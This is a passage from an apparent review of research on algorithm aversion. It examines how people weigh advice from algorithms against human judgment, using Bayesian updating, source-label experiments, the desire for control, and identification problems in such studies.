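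The average guesses in Study 1 allow a rough check of whether participants learned as Bayesians would. Over 15 forecasts, the hit rate was 18 percent for the model and 14 percent for participants. For Bayesian learning to explain how far the guesses fell, participants' initial beliefs must have carried as much weight as about 9 earlier predictions by the model and 20 of their own. Those numbers are plausible for people who know more about their own judgment than about an unfamiliar formula. But people who saw both sets of forecasts guessed a 37 percent hit rate for the model, which would require initial beliefs with the weight of about 29 predictions. The averages fit Bayesian learning only loosely, and they can't establish that any individual learned that way.

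The Beta calculation also assumes that an error is evidence only about the model's general accuracy. In practice, one error can reveal a fault that affects many cases, such as a program reading weights in pounds as kilograms. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the model has such a fault. The model would be right 95 percent of the time without the fault and 30 percent of the time with it, so she expects it to be right 91.8 percent of the time. After one error, the probability of a fault rises to 42 percent and the model's expected accuracy falls to 67.4 percent, slightly below the colleague's 70 percent.

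She should now switch away from the model, at least until somebody has checked it. But if its next prediction is correct, its expected accuracy rises to 0.827 and she should go back to it. A user who is worried about a hidden fault should therefore respond strongly to good results as well as bad ones, and should consider what kind of mistake the model made. For a patient who needed 40 hours of care, a forecast of 400 hours is a stronger sign of a fault than a forecast of 45.

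This kind of worry doesn't explain much of what happened in the airline studies. If the model had a fault serious enough to make it worse than the participants, that fault would probably have shown up in the ten forecasts they watched, but most participants saw the model do better than they did.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's beliefs about an AI directly with a Bayesian standard. In the experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its scripted answers had a fixed accuracy in each task, and participants chose whether to accept each answer or act on their own. Across 7,200 trials, their beliefs about the AI moved in the right direction but at about half the Bayesian rate. This underreaction to evidence is the opposite of abandoning an algorithm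 too quickly.

The half rate depends on the starting record the researchers assume. A perfect Bayesian who starts with a record of 41 predictions reacts half as strongly to an error as one who starts with a record of 20. The researchers also compared people's reactions with those of an ideal learner, not with reactions to a human adviser, so people might still lose confidence more slowly in a human than in an algorithm.

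Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs carried over between tasks. Someone who ended one task believing the AI to be 10 percentage points more accurate started the next believing it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard because the AI's accuracy could differ between tasks. That seems too strict, since poor grammar checking could be a sign that the whole system is badly made. But a user who also stops using the AI for travel planning after one bad grammar correction is concluding far more than the evidence supports.

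### Practice, feedback and repeated use

Other experiments in which people saw an algorithm err have had mixed results. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites work by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an expert system, and still preferred the system after seeing it make a mistake.

In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants used three grades to judge whether students had made the honors list. The researchers gave them a simple rule that was right 70 percent of the time and warned them that people who tried to beat it usually did worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway, and did so more when they received feedback. Each error the rule makes looks like a chance to improve on it, even when none of the available facts would help.

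People can use the same information well when they can see how their own skill compares. In a more recent set of experiments, participants judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, with help from an algorithm they knew was right 70 percent of the time. On their own, they were typically right about 95 percent of the time on easy displays and about 52 percent on hard ones. They mostly ignored the algorithm on the easy displays and relied on it for the hard ones. Their average reliance would have described this behavior poorly, since they had good reason to reject the algorithm half the time.

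*Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) varied the quality of the algorithm. The researchers asked 288 participants to look at 12 months of a stock's prices and forecast its price 30 days later. Some participants saw forecasts from a good algorithm and others from a bad one. The researchers told them their algorithm's average error, which was about 4.9 percent for the good one and about 18.4 percent for the bad one. Participants could earn up to 200 points and lost 10 for each percentage point of error in their final forecast.

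Before the main task, some participants practiced on ten stocks and then saw their own results, either alone or alongside the algorithm's. The others had no practice, and when they could freely revise their forecasts, they did not rely significantly more on the good algorithm than on the bad one. An error of 18.4 percent may mean little to people who don't know how large their own errors are. But a more accurate algorithm deserves more weight however accurate the user is, so the participants without practice probably made too little use of the error figure.

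Practice reduced reliance on both the good and the bad algorithm, whether or not participants could infer that the algorithm was better than they were. If Tse and colleagues had tested only the good algorithm, the drop would have looked like aversion. But after practice, participants still relied too much on the bad algorithm and would have done better to ignore it. On average, their reliance on the good algorithm was about right, in that relying on it more would not have significantly improved their forecasts.

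Some of the practice groups never saw the algorithm's results, so seeing its mistakes can't fully explain why practice lowered reliance. Practice may have made people more comfortable with their own forecasts. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, by contrast, seeing only their own results did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the model.

Field evidence from medicine shows the opposite asymmetry. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* analyzed 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions by patients who could use an algorithm or rely on their own judgment. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but they increased their use by a larger amount after making a mistake themselves.

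Habit could produce some of this asymmetry. Patients who normally follow the algorithm will often go back to it after an override, whether or not the override went badly. A fair comparison has to account for what each patient usually does.

Lin also reports a controlled laboratory experiment in which people forgave human mistakes more readily than the algorithm's when they made a single decision, as in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues. When they made repeated decisions, they forgave the algorithm's mistakes more readily. This makes habit a less likely explanation for the field result.

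One possible reason is that repeated decisions let people experiment. A patient who has just chosen a bad dose can try the algorithm next time and return to her own judgment if it does no better. In Study 1, participants made a single choice for all ten forecasts and received no feedback on them, so they could not learn anything by trying the model again. Dietvorst and colleagues' result may therefore apply more to one-off decisions, such as whether a hospital should buy a tool, than to the daily choices of the people who use it.

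### The belief that algorithms cannot learn

When Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with the model, participants thought they were better at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. If they were right, that would justify forgiving a human's errors sooner than the model's, because someone who learns from a mistake is less likely to repeat it.

Expecting people to learn more than the model was a poor reason to choose a human over the model in these experiments. In Study 2, participants' average error was 29.1 percentiles in the first 15 forecasts and 28.6 in the next 10, while the model's was 22.6 in both. Participants had barely improved, and without feedback in the second stage they had little chance to learn more. They were right that the model would not learn, since its formula was fixed, but it was already more accurate than they were.

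In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*) found that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from their mistakes. Some participants saw a fixed summary of an algorithm's past successes and failures, while others saw a record that improved over time. Those who saw improvement trusted the algorithm more and, when they had money at stake, were more likely to choose it over a human. Giving the algorithm a name that suggested learning also increased trust.

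An improving record can make an algorithm more attractive because it suggests higher accuracy now, whether or not the algorithm learns from its mistakes. If it was right 60 percent of the time last year and 80 percent this year, its next prediction is more likely to be right than its overall average of 70 percent suggests. One of Reich and colleagues' studies tested whether their results held at different levels of performance and rates of improvement.

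Changing an algorithm's label is a cleaner test because the label adds no information about past accuracy. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 participants could earn money for good decisions about finance or health care. Participants used an algorithm more when it was labeled "learning." If the label is true, people have some reason to expect better predictions later. But it doesn't show how accurate the algorithm is now, and an agency could attach it to a bad model, so people who use an algorithm more after reading the label are not necessarily judging it better.

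People may overlook that if a model never changes, its old successes, like its old errors, remain good evidence about its future accuracy. A user who gives full weight to last year's mistakes because the formula is still the same should therefore give full weight to last year's correct predictions.

### Decisions that hide the evidence

In the laboratory, participants usually learn the true answer whatever they decide, but a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never find out whether the patient had cancer. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a supervisor who faces this problem in a long series of cases. For each case she has her own judgment and a machine's recommendation, but she doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is. She acts when she thinks action is likely enough to be needed. She updates her belief about the machine only when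 she acts, because otherwise she doesn't learn whether it was right.

A doctor who overrides an algorithm can sometimes still find out whether it was right. If it recommends against a biopsy and she does one anyway, she learns the answer from the result. She learns nothing if no biopsy is done, whether she rejected a recommendation to do one or agreed with a recommendation against it.

In a made-up example, 10 percent of patients have cancer. A better machine flags 90 percent of the cancers and 10 percent of the healthy patients, while a worse one flags 60 percent and 30 percent. The doctor has the better machine. The table below shows the results for 1,000 patients if she trusts it completely and biopsies only the patients it flags. The third column shows how much one patient with each result should change the odds that the machine is the better kind.

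| Machine's recommendation | Patients | Change in the odds | Does the doctor find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a patient with cancer | 90 | × 1.5 | Yes |
| Flags a healthy patient | 90 | ÷ 3 | Yes |
| Clears a healthy patient | 810 | × 1.29 | No |
| Clears a patient with cancer | 10 | ÷ 4 | No |

Each pair of one correct and one unnecessary biopsy halves the doctor's odds that the machine is the better kind. She sees 90 of each, so she loses confidence in the machine even though it is the better kind. The results from all 1,000 patients would be strong evidence in its favor, mostly because it correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, but she never checks those.

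Once her trust is low enough, she goes back to her own reading. Suppose she would flag 75 percent of cancers and 20 percent of healthy patients, and that her errors are independent of the machine's. She now biopsies some patients the machine would have cleared, and most turn out to be healthy, so her trust recovers. She starts following the machine again, and her trust falls again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends when the condition is rare enough. With the machines in this example, that happens whenever fewer than about 23 percent of patients have cancer.

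The opposite failure occurs when most cases need action. If 700 of 1,000 patients have cancer and the doctor trusts the worse machine, she sees it flag 420 patients correctly and 90 wrongly. Her confidence in it grows because she never sees the 280 cancers it misses. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a supervisor in this position may become permanently convinced that the worse machine is better than she is.

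Neither failure requires the doctor to dislike machines, but the model assumes that she ignores how often the machine recommends a biopsy, which she can observe even when she doesn't learn the outcome. In the first example, the better machine flags 18 percent of patients and the worse one would flag 33 percent, so a doctor who knew these rates could tell the two apart without a single biopsy. A real doctor may not know what rates to expect, but she may learn of some missed cancers later, when the patients return with symptoms.

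Even someone who uses feedback optimally can give up on a good option too early. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) studies a decision-maker who can keep taking a risk and learn how often it turns out badly, or avoid it and learn nothing more. She follows the optimal strategy, which weighs the value of learning more against the harm from a bad outcome. When bad outcomes are rare enough for the risk to be worth taking, she either continues forever and learns their true frequency, or stops and overestimates it from then on.

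The manager with a Beta(3, 1) belief about a new model could end up like this. Suppose the model is really right 80 percent of the time, her colleague is right 70 percent of the time, and she thinks only about the next case. She will switch to the colleague if either of the model's first two predictions is wrong, which has a 36 percent chance. If she then stops seeing the model's predictions, she will never discover that it was better. Thinking further ahead would give her a reason to try the model for longer, but she might still stop too soon.

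The evidence she had would warrant her decision to switch, although to an observer she would seem to be overreacting to one mistake by the model. Showing her the model's predictions and the outcomes for cases she handled without it should persuade her to use it again. The participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who saw both sets of forecasts already had that information, so selective feedback cannot explain why so many of them bet on the human forecasts.

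## Discounting advice because it comes from an algorithm

People may distrust an algorithm before they have seen it make any mistakes. To test for this, researchers give two groups identical advice, tell one group that it came from a person and the other that it came from an algorithm, and measure how much the stated source changes people's responses.

Both groups in this design have the same task, the same facts about the case and equally accurate advice, and random assignment makes them similar in skill and confidence on average. The design also accounts for people's tendency to underweight all advice, because that would lower the weight they give it equally under either label.

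### More weight for the algorithm

In their simplest experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. He weighed 164 pounds. Participants then saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that the advice was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average. The table shows the average weight on advice in this experiment and four others.

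| Task | Participants | Description of the human source | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man's weight | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' chart positions | 215 | 275 participants combined | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Man's weight, repeated | 102 | Another participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Visual estimate | 671 | One of 314 participants, picked at random | 0.24 | 0.34 |

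People gave more weight to the algorithm every time, which surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, who predicted that participants would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

The results are compatible with the 2015 experiments in which people avoided a model after seeing it make mistakes, since participants here had seen no mistakes. But they suggest that some apparent aversion to algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment. Logg and colleagues reused the airline-passenger task from those experiments and asked 403 people to bet on a model's forecast or a human's before seeing either. The model was chosen by 88 percent of people when the alternative was another participant's forecast, and by 66 percent when it was their own. Average confidence in the model was nearly the same in both groups, at 3.80 and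 3.72 out of 5, but people were more confident in their own forecasts than in another participant's.

In another experiment, professional expertise also reduced the use of advice. The 70 U.S. national security professionals gave little weight to advice whether it was labeled as human or algorithmic, while the 301 people recruited online gave it more weight when it was labeled as algorithmic. With algorithm-labeled advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the other group's. Logg and colleagues attribute this to the professionals' discounting of the advice, but the comparison covers only three events, and the advice gave one event that did happen only a 12 percent chance. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), however, found that general practitioners on average gave a validated cancer risk calculator the same weight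 as their own judgment.

The last row of the table shows that people can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use it far too little. Participants in that experiment knew that the human advice came from one person and that the algorithm had used estimates from 314 people. If everyone is equally skilled, the best weight is 0.5 for one other person's estimate and 314/315, or almost 1, for an average of 314 estimates. These weights are still the best if everyone shares a bias, because the participant's own estimate has the same bias. Participants therefore fell short of the best weight by 0.26 for the human advice and by 0.66 for the algorithm's.

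Those participants showed algorithm aversion by the definition used here, because they discounted the algorithm more than their evidence supported, but they showed algorithm appreciation by the definition based on source effects. They may not have realized how much averaging improves an estimate. In the song experiment, people gave a weight of only 0.21 to the combined forecasts of 275 people, with no mention of an algorithm.

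### Subjective tasks and slower decisions

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) reported that people trust algorithms less for subjective tasks than for objective ones. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) gives recommending jokes as an example of a subjective task and buying stocks as an example of an objective one. But Logg and colleagues' results for songs and romantic attraction show that people don't always give an algorithm less weight when the task involves taste.

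A label can also change how people reach a decision without changing the decision. For *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues had 46 people recruited online look at 196 X-rays twice. Each X-ray came with advice about whether it showed a broken bone. The researchers attributed the advice to an AI in one block of trials and to a majority of other participants in the other. Participants pressed one of two keys to agree or disagree with the advice.

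Participants agreed with correct advice 82 percent of the time and with incorrect advice 26 percent of the time, and the source of the advice made no detectable difference to these rates. But they took 90 milliseconds longer to respond when the advice came from the AI.

To explain the delay, the researchers fitted a model in which evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing build up separately until one reaches a threshold. A slower buildup would suggest that people found the AI's advice less convincing, while a higher threshold would mean that they wanted more evidence before committing. In the version that fitted best, evidence built up at the same rate for both sources, but the threshold was higher for the AI. The researchers found the higher threshold again in a second experiment, where they attributed the human advice to expert radiologists.

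Van Maanen and colleagues interpret this caution as the mechanism behind algorithm aversion. But people can take longer to judge advice without discounting it, and participants in the first experiment accepted the AI's advice as often as the human advice. A coding error made the human advice slightly more accurate (67 percent correct, compared with 64 percent for the AI's), but this probably explains little of the delay. People responded 125 milliseconds faster to correct advice than to incorrect advice, so a three-point difference in accuracy would shorten the average response by only about 4 milliseconds.

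### Beliefs and tastes

An employer might reject a woman's application because he expects her work to be worse or because he would rather not work with women. Economists who study discrimination distinguish between these motives. Antoniou applies the distinction to algorithms by extending a 2019 model of gender discrimination by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg. Discounting is belief-based when people expect an algorithm's work to be worse than a person's, and preference-based when they dislike the use of an algorithm, however good its work is.

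In the model, an evaluator has to approve or reject an answer. She knows whether it came from a human or an algorithm, and she has some expectation, μ, of how good answers from that source are. She also reads the answer and forms an imperfect impression of its quality, s. She combines the two according to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. If her prior expectation has precision τ and her impression has precision π, she expects the answer's quality to be

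(τμ + πs) / (τ + π)

She approves the answer if this is at least c, which is her distaste for using that source. When a human answer (H) and an algorithm's answer (A) make the same impression on her, the human answer has an advantage of

[τ / (τ + π)] × (μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H)

Suppose an evaluator rates two equally good answers, one from a human and one from an algorithm. She expects human answers to be 10 points better and has no distaste for either source. If her impression of the answers is as precise as her prior expectation, she rates the human answer 5 points higher. If it is nine times as precise, the gap falls to 1 point. Another evaluator expects the same quality from both sources but has a 5-point distaste for algorithms, so she rates the human answer 5 points higher however well she can judge quality. Making quality easier to judge should therefore reduce belief-based discounting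 and leave preference-based discounting unchanged.

An evaluator might also treat both sources alike because she expects less of algorithms but enjoys using them. Her beliefs and tastes can offset each other exactly at only one level of precision, because only the effect of her beliefs changes with precision.

Antoniou tested the model in a preregistered online experiment in March 2025. The 349 participants, all from the United Kingdom, each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Antoniou told some participants that the answers came from academic economists, told others that they came from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and told a control group nothing about the source. All groups saw the same five answers, three of which were correct. Participants earned £1.50 plus £0.50 for each answer they judged correctly.

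Participants saw either objective questions, such as how much a free concert ticket must be worth to someone who gives up another concert to use it, or subjective ones, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing crisis. Antoniou expected people to find subjective answers harder to judge and so rely more on their beliefs about the source. The human advantage should therefore have been larger for subjective questions if people believed chatbots were worse sources, but about the same for both types if they merely disliked chatbots.

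The measure was net votes, the number of answers a participant judged correct minus the number they judged incorrect. A participant who judged all five accurately would have a net vote of 1. The averages below follow from Antoniou's regression estimates.

| Stated source | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −0.59 | 0.94 |
| Chatbots | −0.47 | 0.68 |
| None | −1.63 | 0.33 |

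The economists led by 0.26 votes on subjective questions (p = 0.42), and the chatbots led by 0.12 on objective questions (p = 0.75). Neither gap was significant, nor was the difference between them. Naming either source raised approval of objective answers by about one vote compared with naming none. People who said they trusted algorithms more gave chatbot answers more net votes, but a second measure of trust, averaged over six tasks, showed no significant relationship, and neither did gender, age or education.

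Antoniou concludes that there was no evidence of algorithm aversion. The experiment rules out a large effect better than a modest one, since it had only about a 52 percent chance of detecting an effect of a third of a standard deviation. For subjective questions, the standard errors imply that the results are compatible with anything from people approving the economists' answers 9 percentage points more often to people approving the chatbots' answers 4 points more often.

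Using these questions to tell beliefs from tastes is also problematic. Participants who saw a source label judged about 3.5 of the five subjective answers correctly but only 2.3 of the five objective ones, fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance. This suggests that quality was easier to see in the subjective answers, the opposite of what Antoniou's test assumed. If the experiment had found a human advantage, comparing the two kinds of question might have suggested the wrong cause.

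A more direct approach is to ask people what they expect. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an investment experiment in which each participant dealt with two human fund managers and two algorithmic ones, whose returns were nearly identical. In each of 24 rounds per manager, participants forecast the fund's return, with a bonus for accuracy, then decided whether to invest and saw the result. This let the researchers measure the return people expected from a manager separately from the minimum expected return they required before investing.

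Some people expected less of algorithms, and some demanded a higher expected return from them before investing. These two measures were uncorrelated, and both helped predict who favored algorithms. People demanded a lower return from algorithms if they had dealt with one first. A higher minimum isn't necessarily a matter of taste, since a cautious investor who finds algorithms harder to predict might also want a higher return to make up for the risk.

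Belief-based discounting is warranted if the belief matches the person's evidence, but preference-based discounting never is, because disliking algorithms is not evidence about a prediction. Someone may still reasonably accept a lower return on their own savings because they like dealing with a human. When a screener acts on the same preference, however, the children whose cases she handles bear the consequences.

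### What the label tells people

Participants don't know that the advice is identical under both labels, so they have to judge its quality partly from what they know about people and algorithms. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that any difference between their groups reflects inferences about the source. Giving an algorithm more weight than an anonymous stranger is sensible, so algorithm appreciation doesn't prove a bias in favor of machines.

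An equally sensible inference can make people give an algorithm less weight. Suppose the nurse estimating hours of home care sees an estimate from an adviser she believes to be accurate. She assumes that a colleague would estimate what the patient needs, but that an algorithm would have learned from billing records, which she knows are an imperfect guide to need. With the same error variances as in the earlier example, she should give the estimate a weight of 0.80 if she hears it came from a colleague and 0.44 if she hears it came from an algorithm.

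The difference is a source effect of 0.36 against the algorithm, more than twice the size of any in Logg and colleagues' table. It involves no dislike of algorithms. Her assumption about the training data could be wrong in a particular experiment, but it would be reasonable given what the experimenter told her.

People have more reason to worry about the training target when a task is subjective. A program that recommends jokes might learn from ratings or clicks, which are a poor record of what makes a particular friend laugh. A stock-picking program can learn from prices, which are close to what an investor cares about. The greater distrust of algorithms on subjective tasks that Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found could therefore come from people who think machines have no sense of humor, or from people who have thought carefully about the training target.

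Telling participants how accurate each source is would help only if they also knew what each source was predicting. If an experimenter says that a doctor and an algorithm are both right 80 percent of the time, a participant may assume that the doctor was judging illness and the algorithm was predicting a billing code. To show that a source effect is bias, the experimenter would have to know or control what participants believe each source predicts, as well as how accurate they believe it is.

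### The wish for control

People may object more to having no say in the result than to an algorithm's advice itself. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told participants how accurate a model was and asked them to choose between using its forecasts and using only their own. Some participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it, while others could adjust them within limits. The table shows how many chose the model.

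| Task | No changes allowed | Any change to 10 of 20 forecasts | Small changes to every forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' math scores (Study 1) | 32% | 73% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) |
| States' airline passengers (Study 2) | 47% | 77% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) |
| Students' math scores (Study 3) | 47% | Not tested | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |

The math model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Moving every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would reduce that error to 15.5 at best. Yet letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised use of the model by about 21 percentage points, nearly as much as letting them adjust by up to 10. Participants with a limit of 10 percentiles in Study 3 moved the forecasts by an average of only 5.0, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3.

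If people wanted to adjust the forecasts because they expected large errors, a limit of 10 percentiles should have attracted more of them than a limit of 2. Participants also saw the same facts about each student that the model used, so they had no private information to add. The results therefore suggest that people value some control for its own sake. However, each participant saw only one limit and may not have realized how little difference 2 percentiles could make.

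Being able to adjust a model's forecasts also made people more willing to use the model unadjusted later. In a fourth study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people to use the model with or without the ability to adjust it, showed them their results, and let them choose a method for the next round. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30 percent chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12 percent of those who had not.

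Other experiments have measured how much people will give up for control. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked people to choose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each option came with a description of its likely benefits and of whether it would give advice or make the final decision automatically. In two investing studies, the expected profit was 3 or 21 percent, and in a dating study, a match had a stated accuracy of 75 or 95 percent. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), with 4 as neutral.

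| Study | Average preference | When the algorithm's benefits rose from low to high | When the algorithm gave the user the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 3.75 | 2.57 to 4.97 | 3.49 to 3.99 |
| Investing, £1 of real money | 4.09 | 3.07 to 5.11 | No significant change |
| Dating, imagined | 3.50 | 2.89 to 4.19 | 2.66 to 4.36 |

The average preference differed significantly from neutral only in the dating study, where people slightly favored the human. Profit mattered far more than control in investing, and control mattered more than accuracy in dating. Schaap and colleagues conclude that people weigh benefits against control and that there is little evidence of a general aversion to algorithms.

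Private information is another possible explanation for the difference between investing and dating. Most people know nothing about tomorrow's share prices that a professional or an algorithm doesn't, so being able to reject an investment is of little use to them. But they know a lot about whom they find attractive, much of which won't be in a dating profile, and having the final say lets them use that knowledge. They may also doubt that "95 percent accuracy" in matching people means a 95 percent chance of a good date.

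If an agency lets its staff adjust a model's predictions and they then use the model more, it can't conclude that they were averse to algorithms before. Some may have wanted a feeling of control, and others may have had facts that the model lacked. These two groups need adjustments of different sizes. A limit of 2 percentiles might satisfy someone who just wants a say, but it would be nearly useless to someone who knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply chain companies by Fildes and others, in which experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced error but their small ones were unnecessary.

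## Why common experiments cannot tell the explanations apart

Doubts about the training target, overconfidence, dislike of algorithms and a wish for control can all lower the weight people give a prediction. Most experiments record that weight, or how often people followed the advice, but collect little evidence about what participants believed or wanted. Researchers then have to infer the cause from a single number.

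### One weight, many explanations

Economists call this an identification problem. When several causes would produce the same data, researchers can't tell which one did, however much data they collect. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that people's choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers commonly deal with this by assuming what people expect. Manski thinks it would be better to ask people how likely they think different outcomes are.

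The nurse who estimates hours of home care can illustrate the problem. H is again the variance of her own error, and V is the variance of the model's error about what the patient needs, but both are now what she believes them to be. Suppose she may also dislike relying on an algorithm. The dislike bothers her as much as an extra squared error of kw², where w is the weight she gives the model, so it is zero if she ignores the model and largest if she adopts its figure. The weight that suits her best is

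w = H / (H + V + k)

Her belief about the model, V, and her distaste, k, appear only as a sum. Four quite different nurses could therefore behave identically.

| Nurse | Her own error variance, as she sees it (H) | The model's, as she sees it (V) | Distaste (k) | Weight on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the billing records | 100 | 125 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Dislikes algorithms | 100 | 25 | 100 | 0.44 |
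| Some of both | 100 | 75 | 50 | 0.44 |
| Overrates herself | 20 | 25 | 0 | 0.44 |

The first nurse is right to discount the model if billed hours are that poor a guide to need. The second thinks the model is excellent but doesn't want to use it. The fourth has no complaint about the model. A worker who rejects good advice to protect his image, as in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, could also give it a weight of 0.44. Distaste might follow a different formula from the one assumed here, but many combinations of belief and distaste would still produce the same weight.

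Testing a thousand nurses with the same model would give a more precise average, but every row of the table would still fit it. The average would also be 0.44 if half the nurses gave the model a weight of 0.89 and the other half ignored it, even though no nurse gave it a weight of 0.44.

Adding a second model with a different accuracy lets the experimenter identify the overconfident nurse, but not distinguish doubts about the billing records from dislike of algorithms, because it changes neither. Suppose the nurses hear that the second model's error variance on billed hours is 125, compared with 25 for the first. The nurse who overrates herself lowers her weight on the estimate to 0.14, while the other three all lower theirs to 0.31. Telling some nurses that the estimate came from a colleague doesn't solve the problem either, since a source effect may reflect a difference in V, in k or in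 both.

Paying people to report their beliefs honestly raises a similar difficulty. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, explains that choices reveal beliefs only if preferences are state-independent, meaning that a reward is worth the same to a person whatever happens. This may not be true of a screener who is predicting whether a child will be hurt. Suppose she thinks the chance is 40 percent, and her bonus falls as the squared gap between her stated probability and the outcome grows. If money would mean half as much to her if the child were hurt, her best answer is 25 percent. She would then appear to disagree with a tool that predicts 40 percent, even though she believes the same thing. Tsakas proposes a way to detect whether an answer is distorted, and in which direction, from one additional observation.

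### What 66 of 72 experiments assume

It would be easier to tell the explanations apart if experimenters often varied the possible causes of discounting. Guerdan and colleagues checked whether they do. They started with a survey by Lai and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments on algorithm-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. They added studies from 2022 and recent preprints, then kept the 72 that involved the kinds of prediction they were studying.

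In 66 of the 72 studies, the experimenters changed how people and the model reached a decision, for example by adding an explanation, and compared the results with a recorded outcome. According to Guerdan and colleagues, these studies assume that the proxy label is the same as the target of interest, that the model has all the relevant information the person has, and that decisions don't affect outcomes.

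If these assumptions hold, a person has no reason to worry about a bad proxy, facts the model lacks, or past decisions that distorted the training data. Those are most of the good reasons for discounting an accurate prediction, so any other discounting is likely to look like a mistake. But participants may not know that the assumptions hold in the experiment. Someone who has heard that one model was trained on unreliable records may be cautious about the next model she sees, even if its records are perfect.

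The other six studies include one about selection bias in hiring and the experiments described earlier that hid facts about houses from a model or examined goals other than accurate prediction. Only Gordon and colleagues studied errors in the proxy label. They asked online moderators from Discord, Twitch and Reddit to choose whose opinions should count when a model rates whether a comment is toxic. The moderators were helping to design a model, and the study did not examine whether people followed its predictions. On this classification, none of the 72 studies examined how people respond to predictions of a flawed proxy, varied the effects of past decisions, or examined several sources of bias together.

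Guerdan and colleagues also apply their framework to Dietvorst's admissions task, which used a single definition of student success and left out information that an admissions officer might have but a model would not, such as an applicant's demeanor. This made the task simpler to analyze, but the results can't show how admissions officers would treat a model that used a definition of success they disagreed with.

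An experiment can reasonably leave out target mismatch when its task has a clear right answer, such as counting jellybeans. The results should apply fairly well to other tasks of that kind. They are weaker evidence that doctors or social workers should follow their tools more often, because these professionals may have good reasons to discount a prediction, and the experiment could not have detected those reasons.

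### Payment for predicting the proxy

Experimenters commonly pay participants for accurate answers. They calculate each payoff with a scoring rule, a formula that takes the participant's answer and the true outcome. They usually use the dataset's label as the true outcome, so participants earn more by predicting that proxy label better.

This makes target mismatch irrelevant to the payoff. If an experiment pays the home-care nurse for predicting billed hours, she earns nothing extra for being right about what the patient needs. With the error variances used earlier, the best weight for her bonus is 0.89, but she might still use 0.44, the best weight for estimating need.

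There is a good case for calling this an error, because she knew what she would be paid for and could have earned more. If she can't put aside her doubts about the bills when only the bills matter, she seems to be acting out of habit instead of judging how useful the prediction is. The same habit could do harm at work if she moved to a branch where bills closely matched need.

But the experimenter presumably wants to learn about nurses at work, where the nurse's habit serves her well. The nurse may not have thought a small bonus was worth the effort of developing a new approach. The instructions may also have misled her. If the experimenter asked how much care each patient "needs" and mentioned only briefly that the bonus depended on billed hours, she may have thought she was supposed to estimate need, and done that well.

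Both arguments have some merit, because they concern different decisions. If the nurse understood the payment, using 0.44 was a mistake in the experiment, but that doesn't show that she discounts the model too much at work. A colleague who dislikes algorithms might also use 0.44 and lose just as much money, and her discounting would be a mistake both in the experiment and at work. Payment based on the proxy would distinguish the two nurses only if the first one adjusted to it, and the experimenter can't assume that she would.

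Participants may also give an algorithm little weight for reasons other than sensible caution brought from outside the laboratory. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers shouldn't expect people to have the same goals and beliefs in an experiment as in real life. A paid participant doesn't have the same reason to study a flight's details as a traveler who needs to get to an important event. Many participants also lack relevant professional experience. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) classify the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments they review as novices. A novice who gives a medical model little weight may never have thought about how hospitals record illness.

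A high weight is easier to interpret. A nurse who gives the model a weight of 0.89 when paid to predict bills probably doesn't strongly dislike algorithms. But her agency shouldn't conclude that 0.89 is the right weight for her to use with patients.

### What participants need to know

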